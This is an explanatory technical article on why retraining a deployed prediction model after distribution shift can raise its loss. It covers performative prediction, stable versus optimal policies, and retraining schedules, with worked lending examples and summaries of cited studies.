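# Retraining a Deployed Policy After Distribution Shift: Why Loss Can Rise Over Time

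## What does it mean to retrain after a shift, and which loss can rise?

Banks, hospitals, employers and online platforms use statistical models to make predictions about people, then act on those predictions. An operator fits a model to past data and applies it to new cases, assuming they resemble the old ones. When new cases become less like the old ones, a change statisticians call distribution shift, the standard response is retraining, which means collecting recent data, fitting the model again, deploying the new version, and repeating as needed. Retraining is less dependable when the model itself caused part of the shift, because the new version will then change the data again. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes retraining as a closed loop between model and data, and finds that predictions also influence outcomes in credit scores, election polls, online recommendations,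 traffic estimates and chatbots.

### A lender that refits every year

Suppose a lender scores applicants for small loans. It records each applicant's features x, such as income, existing debts and payment history. For each loan it grants, it later records an outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. It never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a gap researchers call selective labels. The lender's policy is the rule that turns x into a predicted chance of repayment, and so into an approval decision and an interest rate. The parameters θ, a list of adjustable numbers, completely determine this rule, so θ can also stand for the policy.

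A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly policy θ does on a single case z = (x, y). Under squared error, a predicted repayment chance of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on a set of records. Instead of squared error, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which also uses lending as its example, assigns a separate cost to each combination of decision and outcome, so a default can cost the lender more than a repaid loan earns.

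Every January the lender takes the past year's records, refits the policy and deploys the result. This is called ex-post retraining because the refit comes after the data have shifted. It treats last year's applicants as a fair sample of next year's, and does not model how the new policy will change who applies, on what terms they borrow or whether they repay.

Last year's records may differ from those of the year before for two reasons. One is outside shift, such as a recession that puts borrowers out of work and would raise defaults under any lending policy. The other is policy-induced shift, which the literature calls performativity, where the lender's own policy changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the textbook case, in which a bank predicts an elevated risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.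 Valdrighi and colleagues describe slower effects, such as a loan that pays for training and leads to a raise, or one that becomes burdensome debt. Applicants can also rearrange their finances to suit the scoring rule.

A policy-induced shift can prevent the outcome that was predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts an outside shift, the ageing of a patient population, with the shift caused by a hospital model that predicts readmission. A high-risk score prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission, so the next model's training data include a patient with high-risk features who was not readmitted.

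### From Morgenstern to machine learning

Economists and sociologists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before anyone retrained a model. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would prompt activity that changes the outcome, and he concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit predictions do not affect, and in a footnote called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, then asked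 whether a public forecast can ever be correct. If announcing P leads to the outcome g(P), the forecast is correct when g(P) = P. When g is continuous and both quantities lie between 0 and 1, the graph of g must meet the diagonal, so at least one correct forecast exists. But Jordan (1980) proved in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a market under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, also objects that the forecaster would need to know g, including how far the public believes the forecast. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues released the first version of their paper. In their setting, a policy issues a separate prediction for each person, and people may respond by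 changing their features as well as their outcomes.

### The distribution map and the two losses

The central concept is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results when the operator deploys policy θ. For the lender, D(θ) describes the applicants, loans and repayments of a year under θ. The map has no memory, so deploying the same policy twice yields the same distribution, whatever policies were deployed in between. This is a substantial simplification for lending, because people carry debts from one year's policy into the next. Later researchers have built versions with memory.

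Two numbers summarize how strongly a policy moves its data. The sensitivity ε bounds how far the whole distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. The feedback strength μ measures only how much the average outcome moves when the prediction rises by one unit. In Hardt's model, a person's average outcome is a fixed part, independent of the policy, plus μ times the prediction. A positive μ makes predictions partly self-fulfilling, and a negative μ makes them partly self-defeating.

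Outside shift enters through a second ingredient. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Pₜ is a distribution that drifts regardless of the policy, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its share of the blend. The policy causes all of the change when αₜ = 0 and none of it when αₜ = 1. The lender's records contain only the blend. Hardt shows that an operator can compute the feedback strength from two successive refits if the environment stays fixed, but that the calculation fails once the environment drifts.

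Now write R(φ, θ) for the average loss of policy φ on the data D(θ) that policy θ brings about. Keeping the two arguments apart is most of the work, because retraining changes them at different moments. Repeated risk minimization, the idealized form of ex-post retraining with unlimited data and exact fitting, is the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the φ that minimizes R(φ, θₜ).

The refit loss is R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ): the new policy, scored on data from the old one. The deployed loss of a policy θ is R(θ, θ), its average loss on the data it brings about, which the literature calls performative risk. The following identity, an arrangement due to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, connects them:

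R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) = R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ) + [R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) − R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ)]

They call a gain in the first term learning and a gain in the bracket steering. Retraining minimizes the first term and ignores the bracket, which can have either sign. If the fit is exact, the refit policy's loss cannot exceed the old policy's loss on the same data, because the old policy was one of the candidates. So if the lender compares the two versions in January on last year's records, the new one will never have the higher loss.

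### Stable policies and optimal policies

A policy θ is stable if no other policy has a lower loss on D(θ), so retraining returns it unchanged. A policy is optimal if no other policy would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. An operator can easily check stability by deploying the policy, collecting data, refitting, and seeing whether the refit has a lower loss on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable policies to echo chambers, because the data such a policy generates never give a reason to change it. Optimality is much harder to certify. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that it requires comparing the policy with every alternative on that alternative's own data, and the operator has not deployed the alternatives.

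Perdomo and colleagues separate the two ideas with a biased coin, which fits the lender well enough. Let X be +1 for applicants who look safe and −1 for those who look risky. The policy predicts repayment with probability 1/2 + θX, so a larger θ means a wider spread between the two predictions. The true repayment probability is 1/2 + mX + εθX. The term mX is a difference between the applicants that exists under any policy, and εθX is the policy's own effect, through better terms for the first kind of applicant and worse terms for the second. (In this example ε is both the sensitivity and the feedback strength.)

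Suppose θ is in use and the lender scores some policy φ on the resulting data. With q = m + εθ, the outcome has variance 1/4 − q², and the prediction misses the true probability by q − φ, up to sign. The average squared error is therefore

R(φ, θ) = 1/4 − q² + (q − φ)² = 1/4 − 2φ(m + εθ) + φ².

Retraining holds θ fixed and minimizes over φ, which gives φ = m + εθ. The policy is stable when φ = θ, that is, when θ = m/(1 − ε). To find the optimal policy, set φ = θ before minimizing. The deployed loss is then 1/4 − 2mθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², and for ε below 1/2 its minimum lies at θ = m/(1 − 2ε). For m = 0.2 and ε = 0.2:

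| Policy | θ | Predicted repayment, safe-looking | Actual repayment, safe-looking | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if ε were 0 | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable policy exactly predicts the repayment rates of the people it scores. The optimal policy, which is optimal only in having the lowest deployed loss, exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of applicant. Its loss is lower because the exaggeration widens the actual difference in repayment rates, which makes repayment easier to predict. Part of this widening comes from harm to risky-looking applicants, whose repayment rate falls from 25% to 23.3%.

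A lender that started at the optimal policy, θ = 1/3, would move away from it by retraining. The best fit to the data from that policy is θ = 0.267, which lowers the loss on that data from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But deploying the new policy weakens the effect that had made applicants predictable, and its loss after deployment is 0.1860. With further rounds of retraining, the deployed loss rises towards 0.1875, the value at the stable policy.

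The gap is small because the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for losses that curve steeply enough, the distance between a stable and an optimal policy is at most proportional to ε. Under strong feedback, a small gap is not guaranteed. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives a learning method that always finds well-calibrated predictions when predictions influence outcomes but not features, a practical procedure that the 1954 results lacked. He also proves that such predictions, though stable and correct on average, can have the highest deployed loss of any policy under comparison. This happens in the coin example when m = 0 and ε = 0.8, with θ kept between −1/2 and 1/2 so that predictions remain probabilities. The only stable policy is θ = 0, which correctly predicts 50% for everyone and has a deployed loss of 0.25. The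 policy θ = 1/2 predicts certain repayment for one kind of applicant and certain default for the other, is right nine times in ten, and has a loss of 0.10. Retraining from θ = 1/2 shrinks θ by a fifth each round, moving it toward θ = 0, the policy with the highest loss.

### Five meanings of "retraining increased the loss"

The phrase can refer to at least five different comparisons, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

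- The loss is higher than before the update. This sets the new policy's deployed loss this year against the old policy's deployed loss last year. It is the comparison the lender can read most directly from its books, and it blends both kinds of shift. A recession alone can produce it.

- The loss is higher than if the old policy had stayed. Here both policies face the same year, though only one of them is in use, so the lender has to estimate the other figure or run an experiment. Suppose the loss rises from 0.15 to 0.19 in a recession, and the old policy would have reached 0.22. Retraining helped, although the loss went up. In the coin example, which has no outside shift and no memory, this comparison and the before-and-after one coincide.

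- The loss is higher than the best achievable. Lee and Zrnic measure this as regret, the sum over all rounds of the gap between the deployed loss and that of the best policy for that round, which outside shift may change from one round to the next. Regret can persist while every update helps. A lender that starts the first coin at θ = 0 sees its deployed loss fall from 0.25 to 0.194 to 0.189 and on towards 0.1875, and never gets to 0.1833.

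- The loss is higher for one group. An average can fall while the figure for a minority of applicants climbs. Valdrighi and colleagues keep the lender's loss apart from the loss of each demographic group, which they compute from what a decision costs the applicants, for instance a refusal to someone who would have repaid.

- The loss is higher on the true goal while the measured score improves. Kehrenberg and colleagues connect some cases of this kind to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it. But nobody has to game anything. Valdrighi and colleagues find that when the lender's loss counts only wrong decisions, it can fall after deployment because applicants have become less creditworthy: the lender turns them down, and is more often right to.

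## When the world changes for outside reasons, when does retraining help?

If the lender's policy did not affect who applies or who repays, the steering term would be zero, and a policy's loss on current data would equal its deployed loss. If the records were also plentiful and next year resembled them, refitting would find the policy with the lowest deployed loss, so it could not do worse than keeping the old one.

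A children's hospital in Perth comes close to this case. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 emergency visits from mid-2018 to mid-2024. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission from the triage record, and adding up these chances for a day's patients gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. They replayed five years of visits under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none. Without retraining, the forecast missed by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.47 to 1.78 over the same years. Over the whole period, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly (an average error of 2.73 beds against 2.57) and used a quarter of the computing. Yearly retraining averaged 4.08.

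The model in the replay was never in use, so it could not have changed anyone's admission, which is the favourable condition for retraining. Outcomes also arrive within a day or so, and the hospital sees nearly 190 children a day. Retraining under outside shift is harder when any of these three conditions is missing.

### Too few recent records

After a shift, old records are biased and there are few new ones. Suppose the lender made 10,000 loans to one kind of applicant before a recession, and 80% of the borrowers repaid. The recession lowers the true repayment rate to 77%, and the lender has outcomes for only 100 loans made since. Its policy for this group is a single number, the predicted chance of repayment.

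Under squared error, the expected loss on future loans is an unavoidable 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771 plus the mean squared error of the lender's estimate. The old policy's estimate has a mean squared error of 0.03² + 0.16/10,000, or about 0.0009, nearly all from bias. Refitting on the 100 recent loans removes the bias, but sampling noise gives the new estimate a mean squared error of 0.1771/100, or about 0.0018.

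The lender could also blend the two estimates. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the error when the old estimate has weight β and the new one 1 − β:

E(β) = β² (M² + σ²/nₒ) + (1 − β)² σ²/n_f

Here M is the size of the shift, σ² is the variance of a single outcome, and nₒ and n_f are the numbers of old and fresh records. The error is lowest at

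β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/nₒ + σ²/n_f).

With the lender's numbers, and each period's own variance, β* is 0.66.

| Policy | Average prediction | Expected loss on the 100 recent loans | Expected loss on future loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 0.1780 | 0.1780 |
| Refit on 100 recent loans | 77% | 0.1753 | 0.1789 |
| Blend, 66% old | 79% | 0.1765 | 0.1777 |

The refit looks best on the recent loans because the lender fitted it to them, including their chance fluctuations. Once deployed, it has the highest loss of the three. Ordinary overfitting can therefore cause a refit to lower the loss on the data at hand but raise the deployed loss, even without any feedback. More data fixes the problem in this case. With at least 194 recent loans, the refit beats the old policy on average, and with 1,000 its expected loss is 0.1773.

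Blending is hard to do well because β* depends on M, and the lender has to estimate M from the same 100 loans. Their repayment rate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, which is larger than the shift itself. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) gives a method for choosing how far back to take data from without knowing M. The method compares the estimate from a long window with estimates from shorter ones, and treats only the disagreement that sampling noise cannot explain as bias.

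### Reversals, stale records and late outcomes

Retraining can raise loss if conditions reverse before the new policy is deployed. Suppose a lender refits on a recession year, when repayment fell from 80% to 70%, and deploys the result after repayment has returned to 80%. The refit adds 0.01 to the expected loss, while the old policy would have added nothing. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) describes a case with both this problem and a shortage of data. The researchers had one year of post-pandemic records, which was too little to retrain on, and one of their methods normally trains on the preceding year, which fell during the pandemic. They kept their pre-pandemic models, whose errors grew considerably for every part of the day except the night.

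Yang and colleagues measured the harm from discarding old data when a change reverses, using a simulated walking robot that keeps learning from its stored experience. They compared training on the full history with training on only the newest 10,000 steps. When they permanently halved the response of the robot's motors, dropping the older data raised its average score from 177 to 323. Dropping it lowered the score from 481 to 290 when the motors alternated between full and half response, and from 936 to 735 when nothing changed. A third strategy, which kept a varied sample of past experience, scored 387 after the permanent change and 484 under alternation. When nothing changed, it scored 816, compared with 936 for the full history. This third strategy looks like a sensible default for an operator who expects change but does not know whether it will last.

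Whether old records mislead also depends on what has changed. They are still accurate if only the lender's mix of applicants has changed, but not if people with the same features now repay at different rates. *ANML* (2026) reports a small test of this on wine samples with artificial drift. Giving older samples less weight cut the error from 14.4% to 12.6% when the labels drifted at a moderate rate, but raised it by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points when only the features drifted. Favouring recent data also doesn't protect against a sudden break if all the data predate it. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* reports that neither giving earlier patients less weight nor training on only the last six months of data before COVID-19 prevented the model from degrading when the pandemic came.

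Loans take years to resolve, which adds a delay that retraining cannot remove. *DT-GOL* (2026) explains that when outcomes arrive L steps late, each update fits the distribution from L steps ago but must predict on today's. Suppose repayment falls by one percentage point a year, the newest loans with known outcomes are two years old, and the lender fits its policy to three years of them. The average record is then three years old, so the prediction is three points too high every year, however many loans the lender has. Retraining still helps here because it holds the error at three points, while an unchanged policy's error grows by a point a year.

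### When to retrain

Many operators retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a statistical test detects a shift, but detection is a poor guide to how much harm a shift does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, examined models that output a set of candidate answers meant to include the true one. Standard tests flagged a shift in all eight prediction tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of reliability. Quarterly retraining raised the share of sets that included the true answer by 18.9 percentage points on one task, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On another task, the share rose from 0.0% to only 2.2%.

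Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a trade-off between two costs. Over T periods the operator pays

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period),

where α is the cost of one retraining, in units of the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If models trained in successive periods never differ by more than L in error rate, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With eight periods, α = 0.5 and L = 0.01, the bound is 0.93, so the operator should not retrain at all.

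Their method fits a simple regression to the performance of a few past models on later data, then uses it to forecast the error rates of future models. It retrains when a pessimistic estimate of the total cost, the 95th percentile, is lower with retraining than without. Across a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets and the second lowest on the other, which concerned flight delays. On electricity prices, it retrained an average of 0.1 times when the retraining cost was high and 2.5 times when it was low. With perfect foresight, the averages would have been 0 and 5.6, so the method retrained too rarely when the cost was low. A common drift detector averaged 1.0 in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost.

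*Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining* (Katz, 2026) instead derives a threshold for when to retrain. Let ρ be the probability that the deployed model is stale. The expected cost of retraining is (1 − ρ) times the cost of an unnecessary retraining, and the expected cost of waiting is ρ times the cost of one more period with a stale model. If an unnecessary retraining costs twice as much as a period with a stale model, the operator should retrain once ρ exceeds 2/3. Katz estimates ρ from "learning debt", the divergence between the deployed model's probability distribution over its parameters and that of a shadow copy that is updated continuously.

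In simulations of 200 periods, Katz compared the learning-debt rule with retraining every 10 periods, using 24 combinations of cost and shift frequency for each type of shift. The rule cost less in all 24 combinations under gradual drift, in 15 under abrupt shifts, and in 17 when only the variance shifted. It cost more where retraining itself cost little. In the worst combination, where abrupt shifts were rare and an unnecessary retraining cost a tenth as much as a stale period, the rule cost 3.04 times as much as the fixed schedule because retraining came too late. The rule cost less than CUSUM, a 1954 alarm that adds up shortfalls in prediction until they cross a threshold, in only 6 gradual, 11 abrupt and 9 variance combinations. A version of the rule based on indirect signs of staleness cost less than the fixed schedule in 13 gradual, 1 abrupt and no variance combinations.

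Katz also replayed two years of Airbnb booking data. In January 2024, Airbnb changed its payment policy, a shift that came from outside the forecasting model. The rule triggered retraining six weeks later, 16 weeks before the schedule would have, and finished with 3.33 units of excess loss, compared with 9.33 for the schedule. However, the test covers a single shock, compares the rule with a schedule that retrains only twice a year, and doesn't penalize retraining that was needed.

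For lending, the most direct comparison is in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026). They used 1.35 million loans, trained a default model on those issued before 2010, and tested four strategies on each year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining refits the model on the previous three years. Recalibration uses the previous year's outcomes to adjust the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of applicants. The drift-triggered strategy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. Volatility is the average yearly change in ranking quality plus the average yearly change in calibration error. They set the cost of a retraining at five times that of a recalibration.

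| Strategy | Ranking quality (AUC; 0.5 is chance) | Calibration error | Squared-error loss | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly retraining had the lowest loss and was slightly steadier than leaving the model alone. Yearly recalibration caused the instability. It lowered the average calibration error but made the error swing from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that their flexible correction overreacted to each single year's loans, which is another case of the small-sample problem. The evidence for the drift-triggered strategy is weaker than it looks in the table, because they chose its thresholds having seen the same nine years used to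 evaluate it, and the confidence intervals for volatility overlap. The simulation also makes last year's outcomes available for this year's update, but a lender making multi-year loans would not have them in time.

Retraining much less than once per period can be enough. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, first consider data that do not shift, where more records never raise the expected error. They prove that retraining at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at most doubles the total loss of retraining at every step. A model trained at step 8 is used for eight steps at a fixed error rate. A model retrained at every step had at least that error rate over the previous four steps, so the total loss over the eight steps is at most twice its loss over those four. A million steps need only about 20 retrainings. If the error falls more slowly with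 more data, the required number grows only like log log T, where T is the number of steps. In a test on handwritten digits, three retrainings over 10,000 steps led to three to four times as many errors as constant updating, so "enough" here can still mean a loss several times higher.

Drift removes much of this saving. If the probability of any event can change by up to γ per step, the method of Sima and colleagues needs on the order of Tγ^(1/3) retrainings over T steps. For a million steps and γ of one in a million, that is roughly 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no rule based only on the model's observed losses can come close to the best schedule in every environment, so an operator has to know something in advance about how fast the model learns.

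### Updating a network instead of training afresh

Retraining the Perth model from scratch takes only about five minutes on four graphics processors. Large language models are too expensive to train from scratch at every update, so operators usually continue training the existing network on new data, which has two drawbacks.

Retraining can cause forgetting, where training on new data degrades what the network could do before, sometimes including its safety behaviour. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The model got better at Verilog but less accurate on three tests of science and general knowledge. The researchers then added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text resembling its original training data, which almost eliminated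 the forgetting. Text generated by the model itself worked as well as real documents, so an operator does not need the original data. But the fix requires spare capacity. A tiny network that the researchers had trained close to its limit could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Forgetting does the most harm when a shift reverses, because the operator then needs the abilities that the update removed.

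The other drawback is loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new things after long training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, for up to 48 cycles. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its loss fell. In the larger models, early cycles made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model got worse at learning it, the two smallest right after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The decline also appeared in training without any switches between languages, so abrupt shifts are not its only cause. It began later in larger models, but the delay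 grew more slowly than model size, and the researchers expect that scale alone will not prevent the problem.

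## How can every refit improve the model and the deployed loss still rise?

A refit to a small sample can raise the deployed loss whether or not the policy affects the data. If the policy does affect the data, the deployed loss can rise even with unlimited records and a perfect fit.

### Splitting an update in two

Suppose the lender replaces policy θₜ with its refit θₜ₊₁. The deployed loss changes by R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) − R(θₜ, θₜ). Subtracting and adding the refit loss R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ) gives

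change = [R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ) − R(θₜ, θₜ)] + [R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) − R(θₜ₊₁, θₜ)].

The first bracket, the fitting term, compares the new and old policies on the old policy's data. With an exact fit, it is never positive. The second bracket, the shift term, is the steering part of the deployed loss and can have either sign. The deployed loss rises exactly when the shift term is larger than the gain from fitting.

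Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the loss R(φ, θ) as a landscape, with the fitted policy φ on one axis and the deployed policy θ on the other. Every policy in use lies on the diagonal, where φ = θ. Fitting moves φ off the diagonal while θ stays fixed, and this never raises the loss. Deployment then returns to the diagonal by changing θ to match φ, which may raise or lower the loss. A lender that tests both versions on last year's records measures only the change in loss from fitting.

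### A forecast that makes outcomes less predictable

Suppose a lender finances market traders. It forecasts a trader's profit over the coming year, in thousands of pounds, and lends more when the forecast is higher. To keep the policy to a single number, let every trader receive the same forecast θ. Bigger loans raise the average profit, but they also let traders take bigger risks, so profits vary more. A trader's profit is

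z = (1 + 0.25θ) z₀ + 1 + 0.5θ,

where z₀ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The average profit is therefore 1 + 0.5θ, which makes the feedback strength 0.5, and the standard deviation is 1 + 0.25θ. The loss is ½(θ − z)², half the squared error. For a forecast φ on data from policy θ, the average loss is

R(φ, θ) = ½(φ − 1 − 0.5θ)² + ½(1 + 0.25θ)².

The first part comes from the gap between φ and the average, and the second from the spread around the average. Since φ appears only in the first part, the best refit is the current average, φ = 1 + 0.5θ. A lender that starts at θ = 0 moves to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2.

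| Update | Fitting term | Refit loss | Shift term | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 | | | | 1.000 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.500 | 0.500 | +0.406 | 0.906 |
| 1 to 1.5 | −0.125 | 0.781 | +0.195 | 0.977 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | −0.031 | 0.945 | +0.096 | 1.041 |
| 1.75 to 1.875 | −0.008 | 1.033 | +0.047 | 1.081 |
| Limit at 2 | 0 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 |

The first update lowers the deployed loss and every later one raises it, although each update lowers the loss on current data. Before the second update, the lender's forecast is 1, but the traders have averaged a profit of 1.5. Raising the forecast to 1.5 removes that error, so the lender expects the loss to fall by 0.125, to 0.781. But the higher forecast leads to bigger loans, which raise the average profit to 1.75. The forecast is again too low, by 0.25, which adds 0.031 to the loss. The standard deviation also grows, from 1.25 to 1.375, which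 adds another 0.164. The resulting loss is 0.977, up from 0.906 before the update.

The optimal policy is θ = 0.8. Under it, the average profit is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the deployed loss is 0.900, of which 0.18 comes from missing the average and 0.72 from the spread. The first retraining update moved θ past this value.

Whether retraining looks harmful depends on the starting policy. An update from any policy between 0.4 and 2 raises the deployed loss. A lender that starts at θ = 4 moves to 3, then 2.5, and its deployed loss falls each year, from 2.500 to 1.656 to 1.352. It ends at the same stable policy as a lender that starts between 0.4 and 2, with the same loss of 1.125.

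A lower deployed loss isn't necessarily better for the traders. Their profits average 1.4 under the optimal policy and 2 under the stable one. The loss measures only how closely the forecast matches those profits, and small loans keep profits predictable.

### Why the later updates do the harm

As updates get smaller, the gain from fitting shrinks faster than the harm from the shift. If an update raises the forecast by d, fitting changes the loss by −½d² and the shift adds 0.25sd + 0.156d², where s is the standard deviation before the update. Halving d cuts the gain to a quarter but only halves the 0.25sd term, so when updates are small enough, the harm exceeds the gain and the deployed loss rises.

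*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes the same problem using the slope of the deployed loss. The slope has two parts, one from changing the policy while the data stay fixed and one from the resulting change in the data. Retraining uses only the first part. In the traders example, the two parts are −0.6 and +0.6 at θ = 0.8, so they cancel and the deployed loss is at its minimum. At the stable policy, θ = 2, they are 0 and +0.375, so refitting leaves the policy unchanged even though a slightly lower forecast would reduce the deployed loss.

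Under squared error, a refit depends on the mean outcome and not on the variance that the policy creates. In Hardt's model, the refit depends only on the average outcome for each kind of case. The policy can change how common each kind is without affecting the fit, as long as no kind disappears and no new one appears. So if a new policy attracts applicants whose outcomes are harder to predict, the deployed loss can rise even though the refit gives the correct average for every kind of applicant.

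### How large is the gap between stable and optimal?

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, solve the general version of this example. They let the outcome be

z = (σ₀ + σθ) z₀ + μ₀ + μθ,

where μ is the feedback strength, below 1, and σ is the rise in the standard deviation per unit of θ. The constants μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation at θ = 0. With the same loss as before, they prove that

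deployed loss at the stable policy − deployed loss at the optimal policy = (deployed loss at the optimal policy) × σ²/(1 − μ)².

For the traders, σ = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, so the gap is 0.900 × 0.0625/0.25 = 0.225. This matches the difference between 1.125 and 0.900.

The formula can be shown geometrically by plotting each policy as a point, with the amount by which the forecast misses the average on the horizontal axis and the standard deviation on the vertical axis. The deployed loss is half the squared distance from the origin. Each unit increase in θ moves the point 1 − μ to the right and σ upwards, so the policies lie on a straight line. Retraining stops where this line crosses the vertical axis, because the forecast no longer misses the average there. The optimal policy is the point on the line closest to the origin. The two points differ unless the line is horizontal, and the gap between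 them grows as the line gets steeper.

The relative gap depends only on σ and μ. With σ = 0.25, the stable policy's loss is 6% above the optimum when μ = 0, 25% above it when μ = 0.5, and 625% above it when μ = 0.9. The same effect on the variance therefore produces a much larger gap when feedback is self-fulfilling. Faster or more exact retraining would not help, because it would still stop at the same policy. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) makes the same point about a more cautious form of retraining, and calls the distance between the stable and optimal policies intrinsic to the problem, whatever the algorithm. Kabra and Patel can close the gap only by changing the objective to include a penalty on θ whose size depends on the unknown constants.

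When only the mean shifts, σ is 0 and the gap disappears. If the traders' standard deviation stayed at 1, the deployed loss would fall from 1.000 to 0.625, 0.531 and 0.508, approaching 0.5, the lowest loss any policy could have. Each update would halve the miss, and no change in spread would offset the gain. Kabra and Patel prove that the gap is also zero for forecasts of several quantities at once, provided the feedback is weak enough. Zhao (2022) gives a broader condition in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*. A stable policy is optimal if the error that even the best-fitting policy cannot remove is the same whichever policy is in use.

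That condition is hard to meet in lending. If a share p of borrowers repay, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), so a policy that changes the repayment rate nearly always changes the variance too. In the coin example, pushing the two repayment rates apart lowers the variance, so the optimal policy exaggerates the difference. In the traders example, a higher forecast raises the variance, so the optimal policy forecasts less than the traders will earn.

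A policy that cannot follow the mean also has a gap. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, deploying a policy shifted every outcome by the same amount, but the policy had no constant term to match the shift. A one-feature version shows the effect. Suppose the feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is x + cθ plus noise, and the policy predicts θx. Refitting always returns the stable policy, θ = 1, because the shift cθ is unrelated to x. The optimal policy is θ = 1/(1 + c²). With c = 0.1, the two policies have almost the same deployed loss. With c = 2, the loss apart from noise is 2.0 for the stable policy and 0.4 for the optimal one. The researchers saw the same pattern in their experiment, where two retraining methods came close to the optimum at a sensitivity of 0.01 but made no progress at 100.

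### How much comfort is there in being close?

Perdomo and colleagues prove a reassuring result about stable policies. The distance between any stable policy and any optimal policy is at most

2Lε/γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity, L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. The proof again compares fitting with shift. Let d be the distance between the two policies. On the stable policy's data, the optimal policy's loss is higher than the stable policy's by at least ½γd². Deploying the optimal policy moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal policy's deployed loss is no higher than the stable policy's, so Lεd must be at least ½γd², and d cannot exceed 2Lε/γ.

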